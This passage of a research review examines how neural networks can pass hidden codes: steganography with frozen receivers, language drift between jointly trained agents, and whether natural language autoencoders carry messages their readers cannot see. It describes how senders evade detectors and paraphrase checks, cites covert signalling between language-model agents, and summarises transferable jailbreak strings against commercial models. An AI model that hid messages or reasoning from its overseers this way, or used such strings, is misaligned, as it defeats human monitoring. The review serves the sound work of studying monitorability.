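The method relies on adversarial examples. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) uses the term in its original sense, for images that a network misclassifies because of an imperceptible but non-random change. Many researchers now use it for any input designed to make a network make a mistake. Kishore and colleagues' receiver makes no mistake, but the sender exploits the same sensitivity to imperceptible changes to control up to millions of output bits at once instead of a single classification.

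The receiver is sensitive to tiny changes because their effects can add up across many pixels. Suppose one of its outputs is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values. The sender moves every value by the same tiny amount, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all the changes push the output in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights follow a bell curve, the calculated change moves the output about 80 times as far as such noise typically does. A person doesn't add up pixels with those weights, so the calculated change looks to them like any other faint noise.

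According to Tanay and colleagues, this was an early and influential explanation of adversarial examples, but by 2018 researchers were coming to attribute them to networks generalising poorly from their training data. For a random receiver, which has no training data to generalise from, the older explanation seems more relevant.

In terms of the toy model, the frozen receiver already has a large gain. The sender finds a convention already in the receiver's weights, so the two don't have to develop one together. The case with random weights shows that a hidden code doesn't require joint training. It is weaker evidence of how often such codes arise unintentionally, because the engineers chose the data and set up the optimiser to hide it.

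### Frozen and jointly trained receivers compared

Kishore and colleagues reported that their method reliably recovers every bit at up to 3 bits per pixel. Chen, Kishore and Weinberger (2023), in *Learning Iterative Neural Optimizers for Image Steganography*, compared that method with SteganoGAN, an ordinary jointly trained pair, and with their own system, LISO. LISO also trains the sender and receiver jointly, but its sender corrects each picture repeatedly, using gradients from the receiver. The table shows results for scenic photographs. "Change" is the typical alteration to a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, converted from the average figures in decibels.

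| Bits per pixel | SteganoGAN, wrong bits | Change | Frozen receiver, wrong bits | Change | LISO, wrong bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12% | 22 | 0.00% | 9 | 0.00004% | 5 |
| 2 | 8.31% | 23 | 0.00% | 12 | 0.0004% | 6 |
| 3 | 13.74% | 22 | 0.10% | 18 | 0.002% | 8 |
| 4 | 22.85% | 21 | 5.45% | 13 | 0.03% | 11 |

The frozen receiver made fewer errors than SteganoGAN and needed smaller changes to the picture. But the optimiser spent between 5 and 44 seconds on each picture, while SteganoGAN's sender produces one in a single pass, in less than a tenth of a second, so this result doesn't show that joint training is a handicap. LISO is a fairer comparison because its sender also gets several attempts. On everyday photographs, LISO and the frozen receiver were about equal at 3 bits per pixel, and the frozen receiver needed smaller changes at 1 bit. But at 4 bits, the frozen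 receiver got 13.65% of bits wrong and LISO 0.04%. Joint training therefore seems to matter most when the picture holds nearly as much hidden data as it can.

The frozen method's errors jump between 3 and 4 bits per pixel, perhaps because each pixel has only three colour values. If the receiver were a simple weighted sum, the sender could generally produce any combination of bits as long as it had at least one adjustable value per bit. But LISO's results at 4 bits per pixel show that 3 bits is not a hard limit for a receiver trained to use the available space fully.

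The table is also imperfect evidence about freezing, because its frozen receiver is SteganoGAN's own, which had already trained with a sender. Kishore and colleagues found that a trained receiver gives better pictures than a random one and makes the optimiser less likely to get stuck. In Chen and colleagues' timings, a random receiver took about 160 seconds per picture at 3 or 4 bits, against 44 for the trained one. Size probably explains some of the difference, since Kishore and colleagues gave their random networks 128 channels per layer instead of 32.

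### Subtracting the picture

*Cover-separable Fixed Neural Network Steganography via Deep Generative Models* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about random receivers. In earlier versions, the receiving network had to extract the data from the full photograph, whose own content also affected the network's outputs. Li and colleagues instead start with an AI-generated picture that both parties can reproduce exactly from a shared key. The recipient subtracts this picture from the image received and passes only the difference to the random network.

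They hid pictures of 256 by 256 pixels inside pictures of 512 by 512, or 6 bits per pixel. Hiding a picture typically changed a colour value by about 2 levels, compared with 20 for Kishore and colleagues' method. The typical error in the recovered pictures was about 6 levels, compared with 18. The 6 bits are not comparable with the 3 bits of random data above, because a picture is still recognisable when many of its bits are wrong. Sharing the original also gives the receiver a considerable advantage over an inspector, who has only the altered picture.

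The same altered picture can carry different messages for different random networks. When each network recovered its own hidden picture, the typical error was about 7 levels with two networks and about 14 with four. In both cases the recovered pictures were more accurate than those from a system with receivers trained for the purpose.

A neural detector can often identify the pictures despite their low distortion. Chen and colleagues tested everyday photographs carrying 1 bit per pixel with a detector trained on pictures from similar systems. Its accuracy was 73% for the frozen receiver, 52% for SteganoGAN and 51% for LISO. At 3 bits per pixel, it was above 90% for all three. When they made the optimiser evade this detector too, its accuracy on the frozen receiver's 1-bit pictures fell to 7%, but the typical change rose from 3 levels to 20. Evading a detector used in the optimisation is weak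 evidence of secrecy, as Abadi and Andersen showed with their retrained Eves.

*RFNNS* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which new detectors were trained on examples from each method. The paper's own method changes only heavily textured parts of the picture, and an older statistical tool did no better than guessing at detecting those changes. But at 1.5 bits per pixel, one neural detector needed only 100 pairs of altered and unaltered pictures to reach 93% accuracy. It detected the other frozen-receiver methods even more easily. Freezing the receiver therefore does not prevent the code, but an auditor who can collect examples has a good chance of noticing it.

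### A receiver that doesn't react

*Image steganography based on generative implicit neural representation* (2024) also uses a fixed random network, and claims that any network that takes in an image and outputs many bits will work. Li and colleagues' results suggest that some will not. When they drew the receiver's weights uniformly between 0 and 1, the carrier picture changed by about 8 levels and the recovered picture was still off by 95, too much to be usable. Three standard methods of choosing random weights all gave changes of about 2 levels and errors of about 6. Kishore and colleagues had looked for designs especially susceptible to small changes, the opposite of what designers usually want.

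Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, used receivers that nobody had designed for hidden data. They downloaded two networks that remove noise from photographs and tried to make them output chosen bits. With Kishore and colleagues' method, one of the networks, DnCNN, got fewer than 0.1% of the bits wrong, but the optimiser had to change colour values by 50 to 80 levels, which ruins the picture. Luo and colleagues' own method favours textured areas and accepts more errors. With DnCNN, it changed colour values by only 7 to 9 levels, and 3% to 4% of the bits were wrong. A receiver that seems safe when tested with one method may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one.

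Ordinary performance tests don't settle the matter either. Tanay and colleagues explain why with a classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, w · x. Suppose there is some pattern u that never occurs in natural images, so that u · x = 0 for all of them. Replace the weights w with

w′ = w + ku

and the classifier gives exactly the same answers on natural images, however large k is. But a faint trace of u added to an image now has its effect multiplied by k. They confirmed this on handwritten 3s and 7s, where the error rate stayed at 2.0% as k rose from 0 to 100 and the change needed to turn a 3 into a 7 kept shrinking.

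They then altered the first layer of a larger network that reads house numbers. Its accuracy remained 92.0%, but the median size of the change needed to force a wrong answer fell from 1.5 to 0.067. The original network was robust enough that some of the images altered to fool it looked like the digit it reported. This robustness is desirable in a frozen receiver because the sender can then get information through only by making it visible to people. The altered network lacked this protection despite being equally accurate.

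This is indirect support for using robust receivers. Neither the comparison of random weights nor the one with noise removers tests adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist the attacks. The toy model suggests that adversarial training should help, since a smaller gain requires a larger nudge, but the size of the benefit would depend on how well the network's resistance holds up against a sender built to overcome it.

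### Coarser messages

Storing a picture as a file rounds its colour values to 256 levels. A very faint code can survive this rounding with few errors, especially if the sender plans for it. In Luo and colleagues' test on faces, at 1 bit per pixel, rounding only the finished picture left 0.65% of bits wrong. When the optimiser rounded the picture at every step and corrected for the damage, errors fell to 0.0003%.

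JPEG compression is a stronger obstacle. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a version of Kishore and colleagues' method built to survive compression got 32% of the bits wrong at 1 bit per pixel. An error rate that high guarantees only about 0.1 bits of information per pixel. Their version of LISO adapted to compression got 0.06% wrong, with somewhat more distortion. Joint training made a large difference here, presumably because the receiver could learn to look for signals that survive compression. HiDDeN's jointly trained pairs had also learned to withstand JPEG compression.

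Li and colleagues did better with a random receiver, using milder compression and hiding pictures instead of random bits. When the optimiser ignored compression, the recovered picture was off by more than 60 levels after compression. When the optimiser included it, the error fell to about 9, but the change to the carrier rose from 2 levels to 15. The toy model has the same trade-off, since noise forces the sender to use a larger nudge. Compression therefore shrinks the hidden channel mainly if somebody also checks how much the carrier has changed.

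A hidden message can survive kinds of damage it wasn't optimised for. Cheng and colleagues optimised pictures to survive compression and changes of contrast, then tested them with random noise instead. At 1.5 bits per pixel, the typical error in the recovered picture was only about 7 levels. A rewriting test that uses only mild, familiar kinds of damage could therefore miss a code built to survive other kinds.

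### Withholding the receiver

All these methods need the receiver's gradients, which usually means having a copy of its weights. A sender that can only submit pictures and observe the outputs could estimate the gradients by changing one value at a time. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so 1,500 optimisation steps, the number Li and colleagues used, would take more than a billion queries. Other search methods need fewer queries, and an attacker might train a similar network and use its gradients. Withholding the weights therefore makes hiding data harder but doesn't make it impossible. It protects least when the sender trains for a long time with a reward that depends on the receiver's output, because every training example is then another query.

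Anyone with the network could read Kishore and colleagues' messages, so Luo and colleagues added an array of secret random numbers to the altered picture before it reached the receiver. Without this key, an eavesdropper who had the network got about 30% of the bits wrong in everyday photographs at 1 bit per pixel, where guessing gives 50%. At 3 bits per pixel, only 13.6% were wrong, which leaves at least 1.2 bits of readable information per pixel. An auditor with a copy of the frozen receiver can therefore recover a large part of the message even when the sender uses a key.

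### Prompts that work but can't be read

Words are discrete, so a sender can't change text by tiny amounts as it can an image, but it can search for unusual combinations of words. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to write prompts for a frozen language model, rewarding it according to how well the model then did its task, without using gradients from the frozen model. The best prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, and many still worked on other language models. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) started from readable prompts and found unintelligible ones that produce similar behaviour. These also transferred between models.

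In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised strings of mostly meaningless text on small open models until these complied with requests they would normally refuse, then tested whether the strings transferred to commercial models of the time. At least one of several strings worked for 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2% on Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain part of the success on OpenAI's models.

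So withholding a model's weights protects it poorly if the sender can practise on a related model. But gibberish is easier to notice than a faint change to a photograph. A person who can't tell what the string does can still see that it isn't an ordinary sentence, and a filter that rejects improbable text can catch it. A sender that also had to write fluent prose would have less room for a code, but it could still hide one in its choice between different wordings of the same content.

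## Conversing agents whose shared language drifts

A sender that searches for prompts to steer a frozen language model often finds gibberish that the model happens to respond to. When the receiver also learns, the pair can give the gibberish new meanings. Research on emergent communication studies how agents learn to exchange messages because it helps them complete a shared task.

### Codes invented from nothing

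Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a guessing game for two agents. The answerer receives an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as a green dotted square. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The questioner can't see the object but has to give the values of two of its attributes, say colour and shape, and the answerer doesn't know which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the questioner gives both values correctly and −10 otherwise.

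When each agent had 64 symbols, the questions hardly mattered. The two answers together identified the object, like an entry in a codebook. The agents got every training object right but only 25.6% of new ones, which had no entries in the codebook.

The agents had 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one question per attribute and one answer per value. A person would probably have assigned them that way. The agents instead used the first question to name a pair of attributes, and the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. They got 38.5% of new objects right.

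A more orderly code appeared only when the team cut the answerer's vocabulary to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart, so it had to use each symbol the same way in both. "1" always meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape. This code worked for 74.4% of new objects. The agents had reached a perfect score on the training objects with every vocabulary, so the reward did not favour a code that people could follow.

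Codes like these often work only between agents trained together. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages from a receiver's partner raised the probability the receiver assigned to the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 combinations of senders and receivers from different runs, messages raised that probability by only 0.001 on average and lowered it in 51 of them.

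Joint training doesn't always find a code, even when a good one exists. In a task described in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents could succeed with a hand-written code of two bits per message, but reinforcement learning from scratch did not discover a code. When the sender started with a receiver that had already learned the hand-written code, its score came within 0.08 of the hand-written sender's 0.94. Part of that improvement may be due to a larger training budget, but the result fits the stalemate in the toy model, where neither side gains by changing first.

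### Two translators with English in between

Invented symbols have no overt meaning that could hide a code. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, started with human language instead. Their sender translates French into English, and their receiver translates that English into German. Each first learned separately from human translations of TED talks. The researchers then trained the two together on picture captions. The reward depended only on the probability the receiver assigned to the correct German caption, so nothing checked the English.

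The sender received no gradients from the receiver, only one number per sentence, and learned to produce more of what had scored well. Even this limited feedback changed the language. The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences match a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

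One example describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The sender's English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The receiver turned it into fluent German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. In one run, the sender wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the receiver could translate it as "Kind", the German for child. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the pair must have developed the convention during joint training.

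The receiver also seems to add details that are missing from the message. One caption described a toddler eating a snack at a table. The message mentioned a punk and an airline but neither a table nor a snack, and the receiver's German output described a child reading a book at a table. The receiver probably added the table because of the captions it was trained on, so a correct detail in the German does not always show that the message carried it.

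### Rewards for fluency and for matching the picture

Lee and colleagues tried to keep the messages in English by adding a penalty for improbable sentences. A separate language model, trained beforehand on human text, calculates how probable each message is as English, and the sender's reward becomes

log-probability of the correct German + β × log-probability of the English message

where β sets the weight of fluency. They also tested a reward for grounding, which means tying the words to something outside the text. A network trained on human captions measures how well the English message matches the original picture. The table shows the BLEU scores, with the fluency model trained on picture captions.

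| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Sender frozen, receiver trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Joint, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Joint, with picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Joint, with fluency reward | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Joint, with both | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The fluency reward accounted for most of the improvement. Its effect depended on the language model's training data, and with a model trained on encyclopedia articles the English score was only 21.6. But a fluent sentence doesn't necessarily mean what it should. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the message for "2 elephants and 1 lion" is "democracy is a political system". A reader would notice that "floopy globber" is not English, but might take the sentence about democracy at face value. A fluency reward alone can therefore hide a private language that readers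 would otherwise notice.

The picture reward addresses this because a sentence about democracy would not match a picture of elephants. The network that supplies this reward never trains on the sender's messages, so it acts much like an outside reader. The team found no swapped words like "punk" when they used both rewards. However, neither reward penalises extra information in a message that is fluent and matches the picture.

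Freezing the sender prevents drift entirely. It also produced about three quarters of the improvement in German that joint training with the task reward alone did, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the receiver adapting to captions and to this sender's mistakes. The best joint systems still scored 5 to 6 points higher.

Lee and colleagues did not test the reverse setup, in which the receiver is frozen. A frozen receiver could not learn a new meaning for "punk", but the sender could still drift towards odd phrases that the receiver already translated well.

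### Repeatedly copying a partly drifted sender

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game to test a method that needs no fluency model or pictures. It starts with a student sender and receiver that have already learned to translate. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student pair to make a teacher pair.
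2. Train the teacher sender and receiver together on the task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions, and train the student sender to imitate its English for 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on its messages for 300 steps.

The short imitation phase filters the teacher's language because the student has time to learn its regular patterns but not all its quirks. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a simpler game with a fixed dictionary, the protection against drift weakened when the student spent too long copying the teacher's full range of word probabilities.

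With this method, the German score rose from 15.7 to 28.3 while the English score stayed at 29.4. Ordinary joint training raised German to 27.1, but English fell to 14.5 (the paper's text gives a smaller fall, about 10 points). Drift occurred both in this setup, where Lu and colleagues passed approximate gradients from the receiver to the sender, and in that of Lee and colleagues, who did not.

The method limits drift but does not remove its cause. When the team stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary joint training, the English soon deteriorated. Even while the cycle was running, the sender had trouble with rare words, writing "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall.

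A simpler alternative is to keep mixing human translations into the joint training. With a moderate weight on these, English scored 29.7 and German 27.4. A heavier weight raised English to 30.8 but lowered German to 24.6, and with a light weight, English fell to 19.2. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that mixing in human data can lead to a collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the agents worse at predicting human-written text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

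### Better German from equally good English

A message with a high English score has not drifted far, but it may still contain a hidden code. Drift damages the overt meaning, so a reader can often see that something is wrong, whereas a hidden code leaves that meaning intact.

The results from seeded iterated learning are consistent with such a code. When Lu and colleagues froze the original sender and trained only the receiver, the German translations scored 22.0. With seeded iterated learning they scored 28.3, although the sender's English was no closer to the human captions and no better at picking out the right picture. The messages had become about 6 points more useful to the receiver in a way that neither measure of the English explains.

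A hidden code could explain this, for example if the choice between "a man" and "one man" gave the receiver information about the French. It could also have happened without a code. The new English was more regular, which may have made it easier to translate. BLEU is also a crude measure, because a message can become more accurate without matching more word sequences in one human caption. People who could see the French sentence preferred the new English to the original sender's 60% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

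Two tests could help to settle whether the English messages carry a hidden code. Researchers could paraphrase the messages and compare the drop in the German score with the drop when the same paraphraser rewrites human captions. They could also give the messages to a second English-to-German translator trained only on human captions. Neither translation paper reports such a test, so their remedies are good evidence about preventing visible drift but weak evidence about hidden codes.

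### Changing partners

If a private language comes from two agents adapting to each other, changing the pairs throughout training might prevent it. In *Shaping representation through communication*, Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) did this with autoencoders, training communities of up to 32 senders and as many receivers to transmit pictures. Each training step paired one sender with one receiver at random. Because any receiver might get its message, a sender should avoid quirks that only one of them can decode.

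But the receivers can learn every sender's quirks if each message reveals who sent it. To check for this, the team trained a simple classifier to identify the sender from the message. On handwritten digits, it was right 84% of the time with two senders (chance is 50%) and 9% with sixteen (chance is 6%). On a more varied set of colour photographs, it was right every time, whatever the size of the community. The senders were using different codes, which the receivers had apparently learned to handle.

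To discourage signatures, Tieleman and colleagues added a penalty for messages that let the classifier identify the sender. Such a penalty pushes the community towards one code, but doesn't make that code readable to outsiders. Larger communities did produce messages from which a simple classifier could more easily identify the kind of object pictured. But these communities also reconstructed the pictures less accurately, presumably because fine detail is harder to convey to many partners.

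Hu and colleagues found the same limit in Hanabi. They trained two separate populations of four agents, mixing partners within each. The two populations came to use colour hints in very different ways, so mixing partners had spread a private convention through each population instead of preventing one. Agents still averaged about 20 points with members of the other population, compared with about 23.5 with members of their own, because they seldom gave colour hints.

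These researchers designed other-play for partners outside an agent's own group. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained as a pair settle on one of the nine, but separate pairs settle on different ones. Other-play reshuffles the nine identical levers during training, as it did Hanabi's colours, so the only dependable choice is the tenth, which a stranger can also work out. But *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that other-play can have several equally good solutions that don't work with one another, so separate runs may still disagree.

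Evidence that larger communities produce more structured codes is also mixed. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), later work found no consistent benefit from size alone, but did find one when researchers made the agents differ from one another or changed the ties between senders and receivers. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) attributes the earlier failures to using agents that all had the same learning speed and capacity.

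Resetting the receiver, as Rita and colleagues did with single sender-receiver pairs, also works with several receivers. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) trains one sender with three receivers and resets all three every 40 passes through the data. But the new receivers learn the code by training on the sender's messages, so the code can be easy for them to learn and still mean nothing to an outside reader.

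*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes off-belief learning, which targets hidden meanings more directly than fluency and picture rewards do. Those rewards restrict only what the sender writes, whereas off-belief learning restricts how the receiver reads it. At the first level, agents interpret a partner's past actions only for their literal content. In Hanabi, a hint about red cards would then mean only that those cards are red. Later levels allow more interpretation.

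### Language models trained together

Large language models have much more room for a hidden code than the caption translators had, because fluent prose offers many ways to phrase the same content. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) cites several studies from 2024 on covert signalling between language-model agents trained together by reinforcement learning. It notes that the messages may look readable while secretly carrying other meanings, which would make them hidden codes in the full sense. Testing whether such a code is private to its pair would require giving the messages to a receiver from another training run, as in the experiment with 90 mismatched combinations.

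*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests why training language models together might make their messages harder for people to understand. The agents could stop expressing distinctions that their task doesn't need, while their internal representations reorganise in whatever way helps them coordinate. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument for it relies partly on the translation game and other earlier work, and does not show the effect in modern language models.

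Single models also provide indirect evidence. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only if the final answer is correct. The reasoning is a message from the model to itself, and the reward doesn't require it to be good English. They prove that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, while training on a fixed set of example texts does not. They also report that separate runs with the same starting model and training data drift in different ways. They say a model could therefore fail to follow the reasoning of another model, even one trained on the same tasks.

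They further argue that limiting drift necessarily limits reward, but their definition of drift makes this less worrying than it sounds. Let P(t) be the probability that a person would write a text t (reasoning and answer together) in response to a prompt, and Q(t) the probability that the model would. Drift is the average over prompts of

sum over all texts t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t))

Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 10% of the time. As the model's probability of giving that answer approaches zero, the sum grows without limit. A model that reasoned in flawless English and almost never made the mistake would therefore count as having drifted very far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as language drift.

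The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. In the translation game, seeded iterated learning and the combined fluency and picture rewards each produced better English and better German than unconstrained joint training. However, Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, who found that penalizing this mixing made its reasoning more readable but harmed its performance.

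Two language models can also develop a convention without any change to their weights. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes two different frozen models that learned to communicate in a simple game through repeated revisions of their prompts. Once they had a working protocol, the prompts alone were enough to maintain it. The same language model revised both sets of prompts, which may have helped the two models agree on a code. Freezing both models' weights therefore does not prevent a shared code if something else, such as their prompts, can still change. A code stored in a prompt should be easier to inspect than one stored in weights.

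Models can sometimes interpret a private language without having trained on it. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructed agents to develop a covert variant of ordinary language for describing images. Even when a sender did not share its variant with the receiver, pairs with similar architectures did better than mixed pairs. However, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two copies of the same model can still choose different conventions, and that language-model agents often treat their own choice as the only natural one. Agents that wrote their strategies as computer programs often relied on alphabetical order but frequently disagreed on what that order was.

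## Natural language autoencoders, a jointly trained pair that stayed mostly readable

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of networks built at the AI company Anthropic to produce readable accounts of what goes on inside language models. The pair has kept most of its English, even though it was trained on a similar kind of reward to the two translators, whose English messages to each other decayed when they were trained together only on the quality of their German. It is also much larger than the translator pair.

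As a language model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation holds much of what the model has inferred so far, such as the topic or the likely next words, but people can't read it directly. The system's sender, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Its receiver, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody has a correct description to compare it with.

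### The round trip

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token, and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z and produces its own activation, R(z). The two train together to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, after scaling. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

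fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At a score of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always returning h̄.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's content. Any detail that helps the reconstructor lowers the loss. An explanation of 150 to 500 tokens has plenty of room for a code, and joint training can give the pair a shared convention for writing and reading it.

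### Keeping the messages in English

In the first attempts, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it was a plain copy of a language model, which had never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs that went straight to joint training, the text became garbled while the fraction explained went up, so the pair was evidently able to develop a private language.

The team therefore added an initial stage of supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, received texts cut off at random points and listed the features that a language model would probably be using to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Neither network had seen the other's output at this stage, so their training was independent. After it, the pair typically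 explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

Joint training then raised the fraction explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. For each activation, the open-model version of the verbalizer writes several explanations, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to lower reconstruction error more probable. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on those explanations by ordinary gradient descent. With Gemma-3-27B, an open model, a day and a half of joint training on 16 GPUs raised the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71.

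Gradients do not pass through the text. Within each step the reconstructor is a fixed scorer, and the verbalizer gets a single number for each explanation, whereas the sender in CycleGAN got a gradient for every colour value in the map. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained their version for 500 steps with 2,048 explanations in each, so their verbalizer learned from about a million scores. Getting so little feedback probably makes a faint code harder to find. But it can't be the only reason the explanations stayed mostly readable, because one of the French translators also got only one number per sentence and still drifted. The reconstructor also changes after every step, so the two networks can adapt to each other over a run.

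The other safeguard is a penalty for straying from ordinary text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a comparison with the verbalizer's habits just after the supervised start. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

−loss − β × average of log(P(z)/P₀(z))

where P(z) is the probability that it now gives an explanation, P₀(z) is the probability that it would have given the same explanation after the supervised start, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01.

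This penalty discourages a code without ruling it out. Suppose the starting verbalizer was equally likely to write "king" or "monarch", and the trained one always writes "king" to signal one thing and "monarch" to signal another. The logarithm at that word is log 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69β for each bit. A word choice that makes the explanation more accurate can incur the same penalty, because the formula compares only probabilities, not meanings.

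*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes a similar system for the open model Qwen3-8B, developed independently and posted before Anthropic's paper came out. The system also starts with supervised training, on about 50,000 examples, and uses a penalty, but its penalty is measured against the original language model, which never receives the activation. Its descriptions stayed plausible too. It is unclear how much of the readability comes from the supervised start and how much from the penalty, because the garbled early runs are evidence only about the start.

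### What paraphrasing leaves intact

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction explained only slightly. The drop did not grow as training went on, which is reassuring because a code that was still developing should make the reconstructor increasingly dependent on exact wording. The training did not reward resistance to paraphrase, unlike that of the HiDDeN pairs that learned to withstand JPEG compression.

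Two other rewrites did substantial damage, which may have grown late in training. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. The team expected both to do worse because both remove information. That explanation is convincing for the condensed version but less so for the coherent one. A reader can't believe two claims that exclude each other, yet the reconstructor apparently does better with both. The contradictions could be an innocent way of expressing uncertainty between two guesses, or they could be a habit that only the reconstructor has learned to interpret.

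Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test on one released pair, built for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private dialect. A language model that had not trained with the pair rewrote 60 explanations. Denamganaï measured how far each rewrite rotated the reconstructed activation, as a percentage of the angle between the original reconstruction and one from a different conversation's explanation. The median was 2.1%. Shuffling the words of the explanation instead rotated the activation by 15.2%.

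Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares lies in word order. But scrambling an English paragraph also destroys much of its ordinary meaning, so the 15.2% figure is weak evidence of a private convention.

The pair showed some traces of a convention. For the same amount of changed wording, the outside model's paraphrases did about 7 points more damage (standard error 3 points) than replacement words that the verbalizer itself had ranked highly. 5% of the paraphrases caused a loss of more than 25%, although a language-model judge had classed them as keeping the meaning. Reading them did not reveal why they failed. The outside model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the pair, so its paraphrases may have kept shared wording patterns that a less closely related model would have disturbed.

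### Information in the choice of claims

Paraphrasing an explanation keeps all its claims, so it can't detect a code carried by the verbalizer's choice of claims. Many of the claims are false, which leaves a lot of room for such a code. For example, an explanation of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might name a king the text doesn't mention. The dynasty had 27 kings, so the choice of name could carry up to 4.75 bits about something else, such as the tone of the passage. The name would survive paraphrase, shuffling and translation into French, and a reader would take it for a mistake.

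Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that false claims convey information. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The explanation is probably harmless, since a claim that names the wrong king can still indicate the right dynasty, and a person would pick up the same hint. The differences were also noisy, and the team tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking.

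An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, is harder to explain away. They changed only the summaries used for the supervised start, so that one verbalizer began by making implausible claims. After joint training, that pair explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the standard pair, but a language-model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%. The reconstructor therefore got nearly as much information from text whose claims were almost all implausible at face value as it did from the standard pair's text.

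This is the clearest sign that the supervised start sets the verbalizer's style but doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. It doesn't prove there is a hidden code, because a reader might still guess the topic from the false claims, and nobody has established how reliable the judge was. Joint training also lowered the standard pair's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, but they used different models and counted only claims that could be checked against the text.

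Denamganaï's experiments show why training does little to correct falsehoods. An outside model altered a single claim in an explanation, such as by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and the reconstructor processed both versions. The table gives the average increase in the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation.

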